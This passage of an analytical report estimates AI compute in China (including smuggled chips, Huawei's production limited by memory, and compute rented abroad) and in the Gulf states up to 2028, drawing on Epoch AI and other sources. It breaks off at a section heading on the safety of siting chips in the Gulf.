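An official Chinese figure is somewhat lower. A speech on a government website, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops. That is 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit. The 16-bit reading seems more likely, since the legal and domestic chips alone exceed 0.8 million H100e. The official total may also leave out many smuggled chips.

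### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The paper combines two estimates, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one of chips on sale in China.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips are diverted from supply chains by adding up allegations from indictments and press investigations. The total is about 280,000 H100e, and two cases account for about 90 per cent of it. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. In the other, the Singapore company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100e.

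Courts haven't yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore discounts the alleged total, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling at the median, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

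Epoch AI estimates the number of chips on sale by multiplying the number of sellers by how many chips each one handles. It assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, and that most handle between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who don't use these sellers, it estimates 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

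Epoch AI gives more weight to the supply-chain estimate, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the market estimate. A weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000. The combined median is higher because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two distributions, which both have a long tail of very high values. Some of the same chips also appear in the evidence for both estimates. The detection rate is the weakest input, because Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

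Earlier estimates were lower. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e built on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate is 23 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47 per cent higher in H100e, mainly because Epoch AI assumes more of the chips were Blackwells.

Trade records offer some support. China's and Malaysia's records of their server trade differ by $3.2 billion, which would buy about 180,000 H100e at the price implied by the Supermicro case. This can't simply be added to the 660,000, because some servers may be included in both figures, and trade records don't show whether every server contained AI chips.

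According to a commentary carried by ChinaTechNews, $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips are now in Chinese hands. At the same price, $10 billion would buy about 560,000 H100e. C4ADS (2026), a research group that examined six months of government records, thinks its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

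The flow of smuggled compute into China seems to have grown quickly, from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Part of the increase came from faster chips, and part from the US ban on H20 sales between April and July 2025. Epoch AI doesn't predict whether the growth will continue. Several large smuggling operations have since been disrupted, but each smuggled chip now provides more compute.

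### Does China's use of AI match the count?

ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino, who worked out how much compute China's AI services would need. It came to 2.8 million H100e, almost exactly the number Corvino's colleague Aqib Zakaria had reached by counting chips. The two didn't compare results until they had finished.

Corvino's estimate starts with the compute used to run models at a typical moment. Businesses that connect their own software to a model use the most, about 50,000 H100e. Some 300 million casual users together need only about 1,000 H100e. The table shows the rest of the calculation.

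| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips busy running models | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for this, if 55 per cent are busy | 431,000 |
| Chips for training | 128,000 |
| Total needed | 558,000 |
| Total fleet, if 20 per cent is in use | 2,800,000 |

For training, Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, raised that by half in case it was underreported, and estimated how many similar runs other developers make. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so this training requires about 128,000 H100e.

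The last step in the table appears to count idle chips twice. Corvino describes the 20 per cent as the share of China's whole fleet that is operating at any moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. Averaged over the year, about 34,000 H100e are in use for training, and adding the chips running models brings the total to 271,000. Dividing that by 20 per cent gives a fleet of about 1.4 million H100e. Corvino's range of 10 to 30 per cent for the share in use would give 0.9 to 2.7 million.

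The agreement between the chip count and the demand estimate is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The chip count is the better starting point because its largest domestic items are based on sales estimates, while the demand estimate depends on a utilisation rate that nobody outside the companies can measure.

### Huawei's output in 2026

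Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, worth 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million, worth 23 million H100e. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, though it could reach 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals.

The estimate comes from working out how many chips each source of memory can support.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
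|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

Only 14 per cent of this compute comes from chips with Chinese HBM. The 950PR avoids the HBM shortage by using slower memory. Huawei designed it for reading prompts, where memory speed matters less, and saves its HBM for the 950DT.

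The stockpile dates from late 2024, when Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, which at 16 gigabytes a stack is about 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million, including memory lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million is enough for about 280,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because Huawei probably used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025. It expects Huawei to use up the rest this year and so lose the source of more than a third of its 2026 output.

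The total of 1.5 million chips matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship. Other estimates of its computing power are lower. The Hudson Institute cites IFP figures that put Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or 160,000 to 400,000 H100e by 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's figure would be about 500,000 without the 950PR, so much of the gap could come from whether analysts count chips without HBM.

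Other Chinese companies probably add 220,000 H100e, if Huawei makes about 80 per cent of the country's AI compute, as Epoch AI assumes. With perhaps 400,000 H100e of smuggled chips, China would gain about 1.5 million H100e this year and end it with 3.5 million. The estimate from customs data is slightly higher, since China's 10 per cent share of the roughly 33 million H100e sold worldwide by mid-2026 would already be 3.3 million.

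### Memory and the limit on 2028

CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, has only recently begun to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's forecast uses SemiAnalysis' estimates of how many wafers CXMT will start each month for HBM, and assumes that Huawei's share of the output falls as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

| End of year | CXMT wafers for HBM, per month | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM |
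|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | Not modelled |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% |

Epoch AI treats these as the rates CXMT reaches at the end of each year, and allows five months to turn a wafer into memory and build it into a finished chip. Chips finished in 2028 therefore use memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2027 and July 2028. If capacity rises steadily, CXMT will start about 730,000 wafers in that period. Multiplying the monthly rate for the end of 2028 by twelve would overstate this as 1.2 million.

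Huawei would receive the memory from about 490,000 of those wafers, and a smaller company, XMC, would add about 70,000. Epoch AI estimates that this would let Huawei produce just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1 per cent of the nearly 100 million Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Epoch AI bases its 2028 estimate on Huawei's Ascend 960, which should be worth about one H100e. Huawei would therefore make about a million chips, or nearly two for each memory wafer.

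In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips deliver 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's. Together, these give Nvidia a nearly 200-fold lead in compute. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory, but its chips deliver 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, so its lead is still about 100-fold.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more when models write answers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2028 chips would together have as much bandwidth as 2.8 million H100s, or 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's total.

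Smuggled memory could raise Huawei's output, but even a very large supply would leave it far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese suppliers provide in 2028, it would make about 11 million H100e, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible. It estimates that smuggled memory supports only 80,000 of Huawei's chips this year.

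Processor silicon looks less scarce. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It thought Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month for its baseline forecast. But SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC would, because it has to print fine patterns without the best machines.

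Yield, the share of dies that work, falls exponentially with a die's area:

Yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

In an example from Epoch AI, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a 70 per cent yield. With the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei reduced its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950, which would raise the yield from 18 to 35 per cent at that defect density. Each wafer also holds about two-thirds more of the smaller dies. The 950 has only 64 per cent of the 910C's 8-bit speed, but a wafer of 950 dies would provide about twice as much compute as a wafer of 910C dies.

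The 2028 estimate could be too low if Huawei's chips improve faster than expected. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei showed an accelerated version of its roadmap in September. If its 2028 chips delivered twice as much compute per gigabyte of memory as Epoch AI assumes, the same amount of memory would support about 2 million H100e. That would still be about 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations also expects Huawei's computing power to fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5 per cent in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027.

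Jensen Huang argued in an interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* that China can compensate for slower chips by connecting more of them, because "AI is a parallel computing problem." Huawei is trying this with its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which is due this quarter. It links up to 8,192 chips, with a combined rating of about 4,100 H100e, compared with about 640 for Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin rack.

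Large systems like this can make Huawei's chips more useful, but they don't increase the number it can make. Not every pair of chips in the SuperPoD can exchange data at full speed. Software is another handicap. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. So a Chinese fleet probably does less training than its H100e total suggests.

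### A national range for 2028

Huawei chips made with Chinese memory are only part of China's total compute. The table adds the other sources, in millions of H100e, and counts chips when they are delivered.

| Source | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| In China at the end of 2026 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Domestic chips with Chinese HBM, 2027–28 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Domestic chips with other memory, 2027–28 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
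| Licensed imports, 2027–28 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Smuggled chips, 2027–28 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 4.3 | 7.8 | 14.5 |

The middle figure for domestic chips with Chinese HBM starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make a million H100e in 2028. Chips finished in 2027 will use about half as many memory wafers as those finished in 2028, so Huawei might make half a million H100e in 2027. Other Chinese designers get 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM in 2027 and 35 per cent in 2028. If they use it as efficiently as Huawei, they will add about 0.7 million H100e over the two years.

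The next row assumes that Huawei keeps making chips with slower memory, like the 950PR, at this year's rate. The low case includes none of these chips because Huawei's published plans for later chips don't include slower memory. But Huawei could change those plans, as it did for the 950PR, if HBM stays scarce.

Licensed imports depend on both the US and Chinese governments. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could permit up to a million chips, mostly H200s. By mid-2026 the sales still hadn't gone through because Beijing was debating whether to accept them, according to Straight Arrow News' *The US is winning the AI race*. The middle case assumes China imports about a third of that maximum.

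China would have much more compute if it could import more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. This is consistent with this report's estimate that Chinese companies will make about 4 million H100e from 2026 to 2028, including chips with slower memory.

The middle case assumes that smuggling continues at roughly the 2025 rate, or half a million H100e a year. This could prove too low even if fewer chips get through, because one Rubin is worth about 8.8 H100e, so only 57,000 smuggled Rubins a year would supply that amount.

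China's sources of compute are unlikely to all be at the low end or all at the high end of their estimates, so a range of 5 to 12 million is more reasonable than the table's 4.3 to 14.5 million. Some of the uncertainties also offset one another. For example, if Beijing allows more H200 imports, Chinese companies will have less reason to pay smugglers.

If installation takes three months, about 7 million of the 8 million H100e in the middle case would be running at the end of 2028. The United States would have about 19 times as much as China, using the best guess of 130 million for the US, compared with about ten times as much now. China's share of the world's compute would fall to between 2 and 4 per cent. Extrapolating from the 10 per cent it has acquired since 2022 would give 20 to 34 million H100e, but that would require far more memory or imports than any of these sources predicts.

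### Could Chinese supply exceed demand?

The research firm Bernstein is more optimistic about China's chipmakers and forecasts that domestic supply could exceed domestic demand by 2028. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's memory estimates. Chinese buyers will obtain about 1.5 million H100e inside the country this year. If demand only doubles each year, it will reach 6 million in 2028, about three times what Chinese companies would make in the middle case.

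Demand could grow much faster than that. In Corvino's scenarios for the end of 2026, China needs 5 million H100e if its use of AI models doubles in a year, and 11 million if it grows fivefold, the recent worldwide rate. China has about 4.5 million, including rented compute. Its use of AI may be growing more slowly than elsewhere because the chips aren't available.

Bernstein could still be right if Chinese memory production grows about three times faster than Epoch AI expects by 2028, or if buyers run short of money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. At Huawei's prices, Chinese developers may buy much less compute than they would like. There could also be a surplus of slow chips and a shortage of fast ones at the same time, since developers prefer Nvidia's chips for training. Straight Arrow News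 reports that domestic chips have grown from almost none of the Chinese market before 2023 to more than 40 per cent.

### What one Chinese data centre looks like

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power. Researchers checked satellite images for finished buildings and for colour distortions over the cooling fans, which show that the fans are spinning. They found one AI building operating in June 2025, another in May 2026 and a third in August.

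A fourth building should open this month and bring the campus to about 104,000 H100e, or 7 per cent of the 1.48 million at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives the same proportion for the two sites. Epoch AI expects a fifth building to open in February 2028. It can reportedly hold 100,000 chips, and Epoch AI assumes that 76 per cent of the space will be in use, as in the rest of the district. At 0.51 H100e per chip, the building would add about 38,000 H100e and bring the total to 141,000.

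Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, while Colossus 2 has about 1,190. The Chinese site therefore needs 2.5 times as much power for the same compute, and Europe 2031's figures imply the same ratio nationally. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. At Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, a site filled with GB200s would cost $30,000 to $35,000 per H100e.

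These extra costs probably won't limit China's total before 2028, because memory is scarcer than power. At Horinger's efficiency, the 4.3 million H100e that the middle case adds in 2027 and 2028 would need about 9 gigawatts of IT power. That is less than a third of the facility power the United States needs in a single year to reach the best guess for its compute. Much of China's added compute would be in imported or smuggled Nvidia chips, which need less power for the same compute. Cottier and Bye describe China's energy as abundant.

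According to one unconfirmed report, Horinger will eventually have 50 buildings. If those buildings averaged as much compute as the first four, the campus would have 1.3 million H100e, less than Colossus 2 has today.

### How much compute does China rent abroad?

Chinese companies probably rent between 0.7 and 1.8 million H100e outside China. ChinaTalk's central estimate is about a million. Zakaria reached it by adding up known clusters built by or for Chinese companies, mostly in Southeast Asia, and scaling up the total to allow for unknown ones. The largest uncertainty was about a site in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle.

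*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives much wider bounds, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. Its author thinks the true figure is probably near the lower end, since the upper bound far exceeds anything reported. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), reports that Chinese companies got as much as a quarter of their computing power through such rentals. A million rented H100e would be 22 per cent of the 4.5 million that China now uses at home and abroad.

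Zakaria doubted that Chinese developers could use this compute for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems a minor obstacle, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data inside the same site. A reader replied that China's restrictions on sending users' data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle.

Before the new US rule, China's rented compute looked likely to grow quickly. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the *South China Morning Post*, gave a forecast that it would reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. That would have been nearly as much as all the compute located in China at the end of 2026.

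That forecast is now out of date. To keep a million H100e without licences, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 1,300 data centres, each under the new limit of about 760 H100e. Licences, the exemption for recommender systems, and data centres in the United States could let them keep some of the total, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

Enforcement will matter as much as the text of the rule. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers both a looser, deal-making approach to China and much stricter enforcement, and thinks a middle path is more likely. For 2028, anything from almost no rented compute to about 3 million H100e seems possible. Renting 3 million would give Chinese developers about 11 million H100e in total, instead of 8 million. If they could rent almost none, the *Wall Street Journal* suggests that American companies could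 rent the chips instead.

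## How much compute will the Gulf states have by 2028?

The Gulf states will probably host about 2 million H100e of running compute at the end of 2028, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 3.5 million. About 1.4 million would be in the United Arab Emirates and 0.5 million in Saudi Arabia. American companies would use most of it. Very little is running today. Construction of the UAE's first large site has just finished, and the AI cloud run by Humain, the Saudi state-backed company, had about 1,000 H100e in September.

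### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE plans a 5-gigawatt campus on 26 square kilometres of desert outside Abu Dhabi. Work began in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an announcement on the Emirati president's website.

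Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the first two buildings, with a combined 200 megawatts, are complete. They aren't in service yet. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* says the site is entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt site in the emirate of Ajman.

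| UAE site | Status, December 2026 | Power | Chips | Chip owner | User | H100e when full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | Built, in commissioning | 200 MW | Nvidia GB300 | G42 (likely) | OpenAI | 208,000–253,000 |
| Ajman | Nearly complete | 100 MW | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 104,000 if GB300s |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | Next phase mobilising | 800 MW | Probably Rubin | G42 (likely) | OpenAI | 1,770,000 |
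| Rest of the campus | Announced | 4,000 MW | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 6–9 million if Rubins |

The higher figure for the first two buildings comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. It equals 100,000 GB300s, the number that Gulf Today (2025) gave as likely. With 200 megawatts, that allows 2,000 watts per chip, but Epoch AI's usual overheads bring a GB300 to about 2,440 watts before cooling. At that rate, the same power would support only 82,000 chips, or 208,000 H100e.

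Epoch AI's projection implies about 2,200 H100e per megawatt for the other 800 megawatts, which only Rubin-class chips could provide. The same chips would give the rest of the campus 6 to 9 million H100e, depending on whether the announced gigawatts include cooling, but that part is unlikely to open by 2028. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

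The UAE also has older data centres. DW cites industry counts of 35 to 58 in operation, but these don't show how many contain AI chips.

### When will the full gigawatt open?

Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, which now looks about a year too early. The latest satellite image it used is from November 2025, before the war, and showed the first two buildings partly built and no clear sign of others. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, eight more buildings would all start in December 2025 and take a year and a half, like the first two. The median estimate adds a few months for staggered starts.

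But Khazna was only mobilising for the next phase this month. If the other eight buildings are starting now, the same reasoning gives the third quarter of 2028 at the earliest, with a median of around January 2029. Ajman is more than a year late, so these buildings could be delayed too.

Filling those buildings would take about 200,000 Rubin chips. Epoch AI interprets the reported export agreements as allowing G42, Oracle or both to acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, so the buildings would have needed two years' supply. That limit has probably mattered less since July, when the United States removed the licence requirement for G42 and several other buyers.

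### Saudi Arabia

Humain's targets of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6.6 gigawatts by 2034 (Middle East AI News) are larger than the UAE's. In 2025 it planned to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam by the second quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 megawatts (RCR Wireless, *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*). But in September its AI cloud had 1.1 megawatts running (Ismail, 2026, *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*), though Humain may have other chips running elsewhere.

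| Saudi site | Status, December 2026 | Power | Chips | User | H100e when full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's AI cloud | Running in September | 1.1 MW | Nvidia B300 | Saudi ministries and companies | about 1,000 |
| Humain expansion, first phase | Due to begin this quarter | 14 MW | 6,000 B300s | Probably Humain's cloud | 14,000 |
| Humain expansion, second phase | Planned for mid-2027 | 70 MW | 21,000 Rubins | US customer (50 MW), Humain's cloud (20 MW) | 185,000 |
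| Oxagon, first stage | Under construction | 100 MW | Not disclosed | Nebius, up to 50 MW (preliminary) | 220,000 if Rubins |
| Oxagon, second stage | Planned | 260 MW | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 575,000 if Rubins |
| Amazon's cloud | Announced for 2028 | up to 50 MW | Not disclosed | Amazon's customers | 110,000 if Rubins |
| xAI site | Framework agreement | 500 MW or more | Not disclosed | xAI | 1.1 million if Rubins |

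Humain presumably owns the chips in its own cloud. For the other sites, the owner isn't public.

The expansion figures come from EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), which also reports that the second phase depends on final agreements. Humain has separately announced that its cloud will reach 35.1 megawatts in 2027. This total equals the 1.1 megawatts already running plus the 14 and 20 megawatts in the expansion, so adding the two announcements would count the same chips twice.

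At Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea coast, Humain and its partner DataVolt have started work on the first 100 megawatts of a campus that could eventually reach 1.5 gigawatts, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives a planned capacity of 360 megawatts, opening in phases from the last quarter of 2027.

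For other deals, it is harder to tell how much compute will be in the Gulf by 2028. Humain and AMD agreed on 500 megawatts within five years, and Qualcomm's chips are meant to fill another 200 megawatts, starting in 2026 (Fortune (2025)). So far Humain has received 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators*. Humain and Nvidia have also announced a deal for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, but some of those will go to the United States.

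The power announced for a Saudi data centre project can be many times what its first chips need. Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025) reported Jensen Huang's statement that Humain's initial 18,000 GB300s would go into a 500-megawatt data centre. They would use about a tenth of that power. Similarly, one of Humain's two latest loans pays for chips that need about 25 megawatts, while the other pays for grid connections for up to a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

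Difficulty raising money could also slow the larger plans. Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026) cites a forecast that Saudi data centres will reach a combined 1 gigawatt by 2030. Building half of what Humain wants would take up to $32 billion of debt, probably more than Saudi banks alone would lend.

Qatar and Kuwait seem likely to have much less compute than the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates planned AI capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar at 8 to 10 gigawatts. The Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's 2030 target account for 6.9 gigawatts of that, which leaves about 1 to 3 gigawatts for Qatar and all other projects in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The projection below includes a small allowance for Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman.

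### What the war has changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports that drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March, and that satellite images showed damage to two in Bahrain in July. These were ordinary cloud sites, not AI ones, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a target, with a map showing it next to an air base that American aircraft use.

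Reuters reported in September that the UAE was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites across the country. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defences. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and couldn't establish whether the UAE had approved the plan, or how it would affect cost and timing. The first two buildings are finished, so a redesign would mainly affect later phases. Dispersed sites would suit running models better than training very large ones, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly.

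A security company told Fattah and colleagues that walls and protection for servers would add 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a data centre. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Stargate UAE at $37.9 billion, so these measures would add $1.9 to $2.7 billion. Underground construction and air defences would presumably cost far more.

The war has also stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. That doesn't seem to have prevented chip deliveries, because the first batch of Nvidia chips reached the UAE by May (UAE Preferred's *UAE Advances AI Ambitions with First Nvidia Chip Shipment* (2026)). Chips are light enough to fly in, but transformers and cooling equipment are harder to move by air, so the closure is more likely to disrupt construction than chip supply. Ships can reach Oxagon without passing through Hormuz, but those from Asia go through the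 Bab el-Mandeb strait, where Yemen's Houthis announced a blockade in July, according to ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) rated the risk to Gulf data centres as medium to high and the risk to Gulf investment in AI as high. Epoch AI thought losing the investment could matter more to the world than losing the sites, though Gulf money amounts to tens of billions of dollars a year in an industry that may soon spend over a trillion. Epoch AI also doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 per cent of the world's AI data centres. The region produces about 2 per cent of world output, and electricity costs more in the UAE than in the United States.

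Investment has held up better than that rating might suggest. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, raised $49 billion for AI deals in July, and Humain is seeking $2.5 billion. An adviser to data-centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while foreign investors were split between going ahead and waiting.

The American customers are the larger uncertainty. OpenAI says it is making good progress in the UAE, but it has pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad. The investor Winston Ma warned that without long-term commitments from such companies, the Gulf could end up with "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

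### Low, central and high figures for 2028

The table gives H100e running at the end of 2028, in thousands.

| Source | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 210 | 250 | 250 |
| Stargate UAE, remaining 800 MW | 0 | 880 | 1,770 |
| Other UAE sites | 50 | 250 | 550 |
| **UAE total** | **260** | **1,380** | **2,570** |
| Humain's cloud and expansion | 70 | 200 | 200 |
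| Oxagon | 0 | 220 | 800 |
| Other Saudi sites | 0 | 100 | 250 |
| **Saudi total** | **70** | **520** | **1,250** |
| Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| **Gulf total** | **330** | **1,950** | **4,020** |

In the central case, half of Stargate UAE's remaining capacity and the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon are running. In the low case, the war or the redesign delays both past 2028, and Humain's American customer never signs. In the high case, the full Stargate gigawatt and 360 megawatts at Oxagon are running. The rows for other sites are rough estimates. The biggest risks, war and the withdrawal of American customers, would affect several projects at once, so an outcome near the low end is more likely than it would be if each site succeeded or failed independently.

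In the central case, the Gulf would have about 1 per cent of the world's running compute. Even the UAE's high figure is a ninth of the 23.1 million H100e listed for the country in a 2025 ranking.

### Do the chip approvals support these figures?

The export approvals announced so far total about 195,000 H100e, or about a tenth of the central figure. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* covers G42 and Humain, and the total also includes Microsoft's licence for the UAE. The number of chips delivered is less clear, because the UAE's ambassador announced the first batch without giving its size.

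Old licences are no longer a useful upper limit when estimating the UAE's compute. The country still faces a general licence requirement, but in July 2026 the Commerce Department exempted the Emirati government, G42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The exemption doesn't cap the number of chips, according to Eastland and King in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites, as one reason for the exemption, the UAE's support in the war that also put the campus at risk.

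Saudi Arabia has no such exemption. Humain's share of its planned expansion and the chips it already runs come to about 68,000 H100e, which fits within its 2025 approval for 88,000. The American customer's 15,000 Rubins would add 132,000 and take the total well above that limit, so someone will need another licence, and the builders of Oxagon will need one too.

### Who will use the compute?

In the central case, OpenAI would use the 1.1 million H100e at Stargate UAE. Including Humain's American customer and Amazon's Saudi site brings the total that American companies would use or operate to about 1.4 million of the Gulf's 2 million H100e. Nebius, which is Dutch, might take another 0.1 million. That leaves less than half a million for Gulf governments and companies, and some of that will be in Microsoft's data centres.

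Counting compute by who owns it gives a different answer, since G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE. It would rent them to OpenAI and couldn't train its own models on them during the contract, though it might be able to use them afterwards. The Gulf states will also own compute in other countries. The UAE has promised to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, and some of the 600,000 chips in Humain's plan are for the United States.

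### A consultancy's estimate of demand

*Meeting the compute imperative in the Gulf countries* (2026), by PwC's strategy consulting arm, Strategy&, estimates that the region will need 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs by 2028. Strategy& estimated how many tokens AI models would process for the region in training, fine-tuning and everyday use, then converted that number into operations per second, and then into GPUs.

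The GPU model is not specified, and the estimate varies almost ninefold depending on which one is used. It is 0.4 to 0.5 million H100e if the chips are H100s, 1.0 to 1.3 million if they are GB300s, and 3.5 to 4.4 million if they are Rubins.

Strategy&'s estimate measures what the region's own users would need, so it doesn't predict how many chips will arrive. A supply forecast counts the chips that companies can buy, power and install, whoever uses them. It therefore includes OpenAI's chips in Abu Dhabi, even if they mostly serve customers elsewhere. Strategy& itself expects the Gulf to export compute. In the central case, the region hosts 2 million H100e, and the compute left for Gulf users would roughly meet their estimated need if Strategy& meant H100s, but less than half of it if Strategy& meant GB300s.

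### Is it safe to put the chips there?

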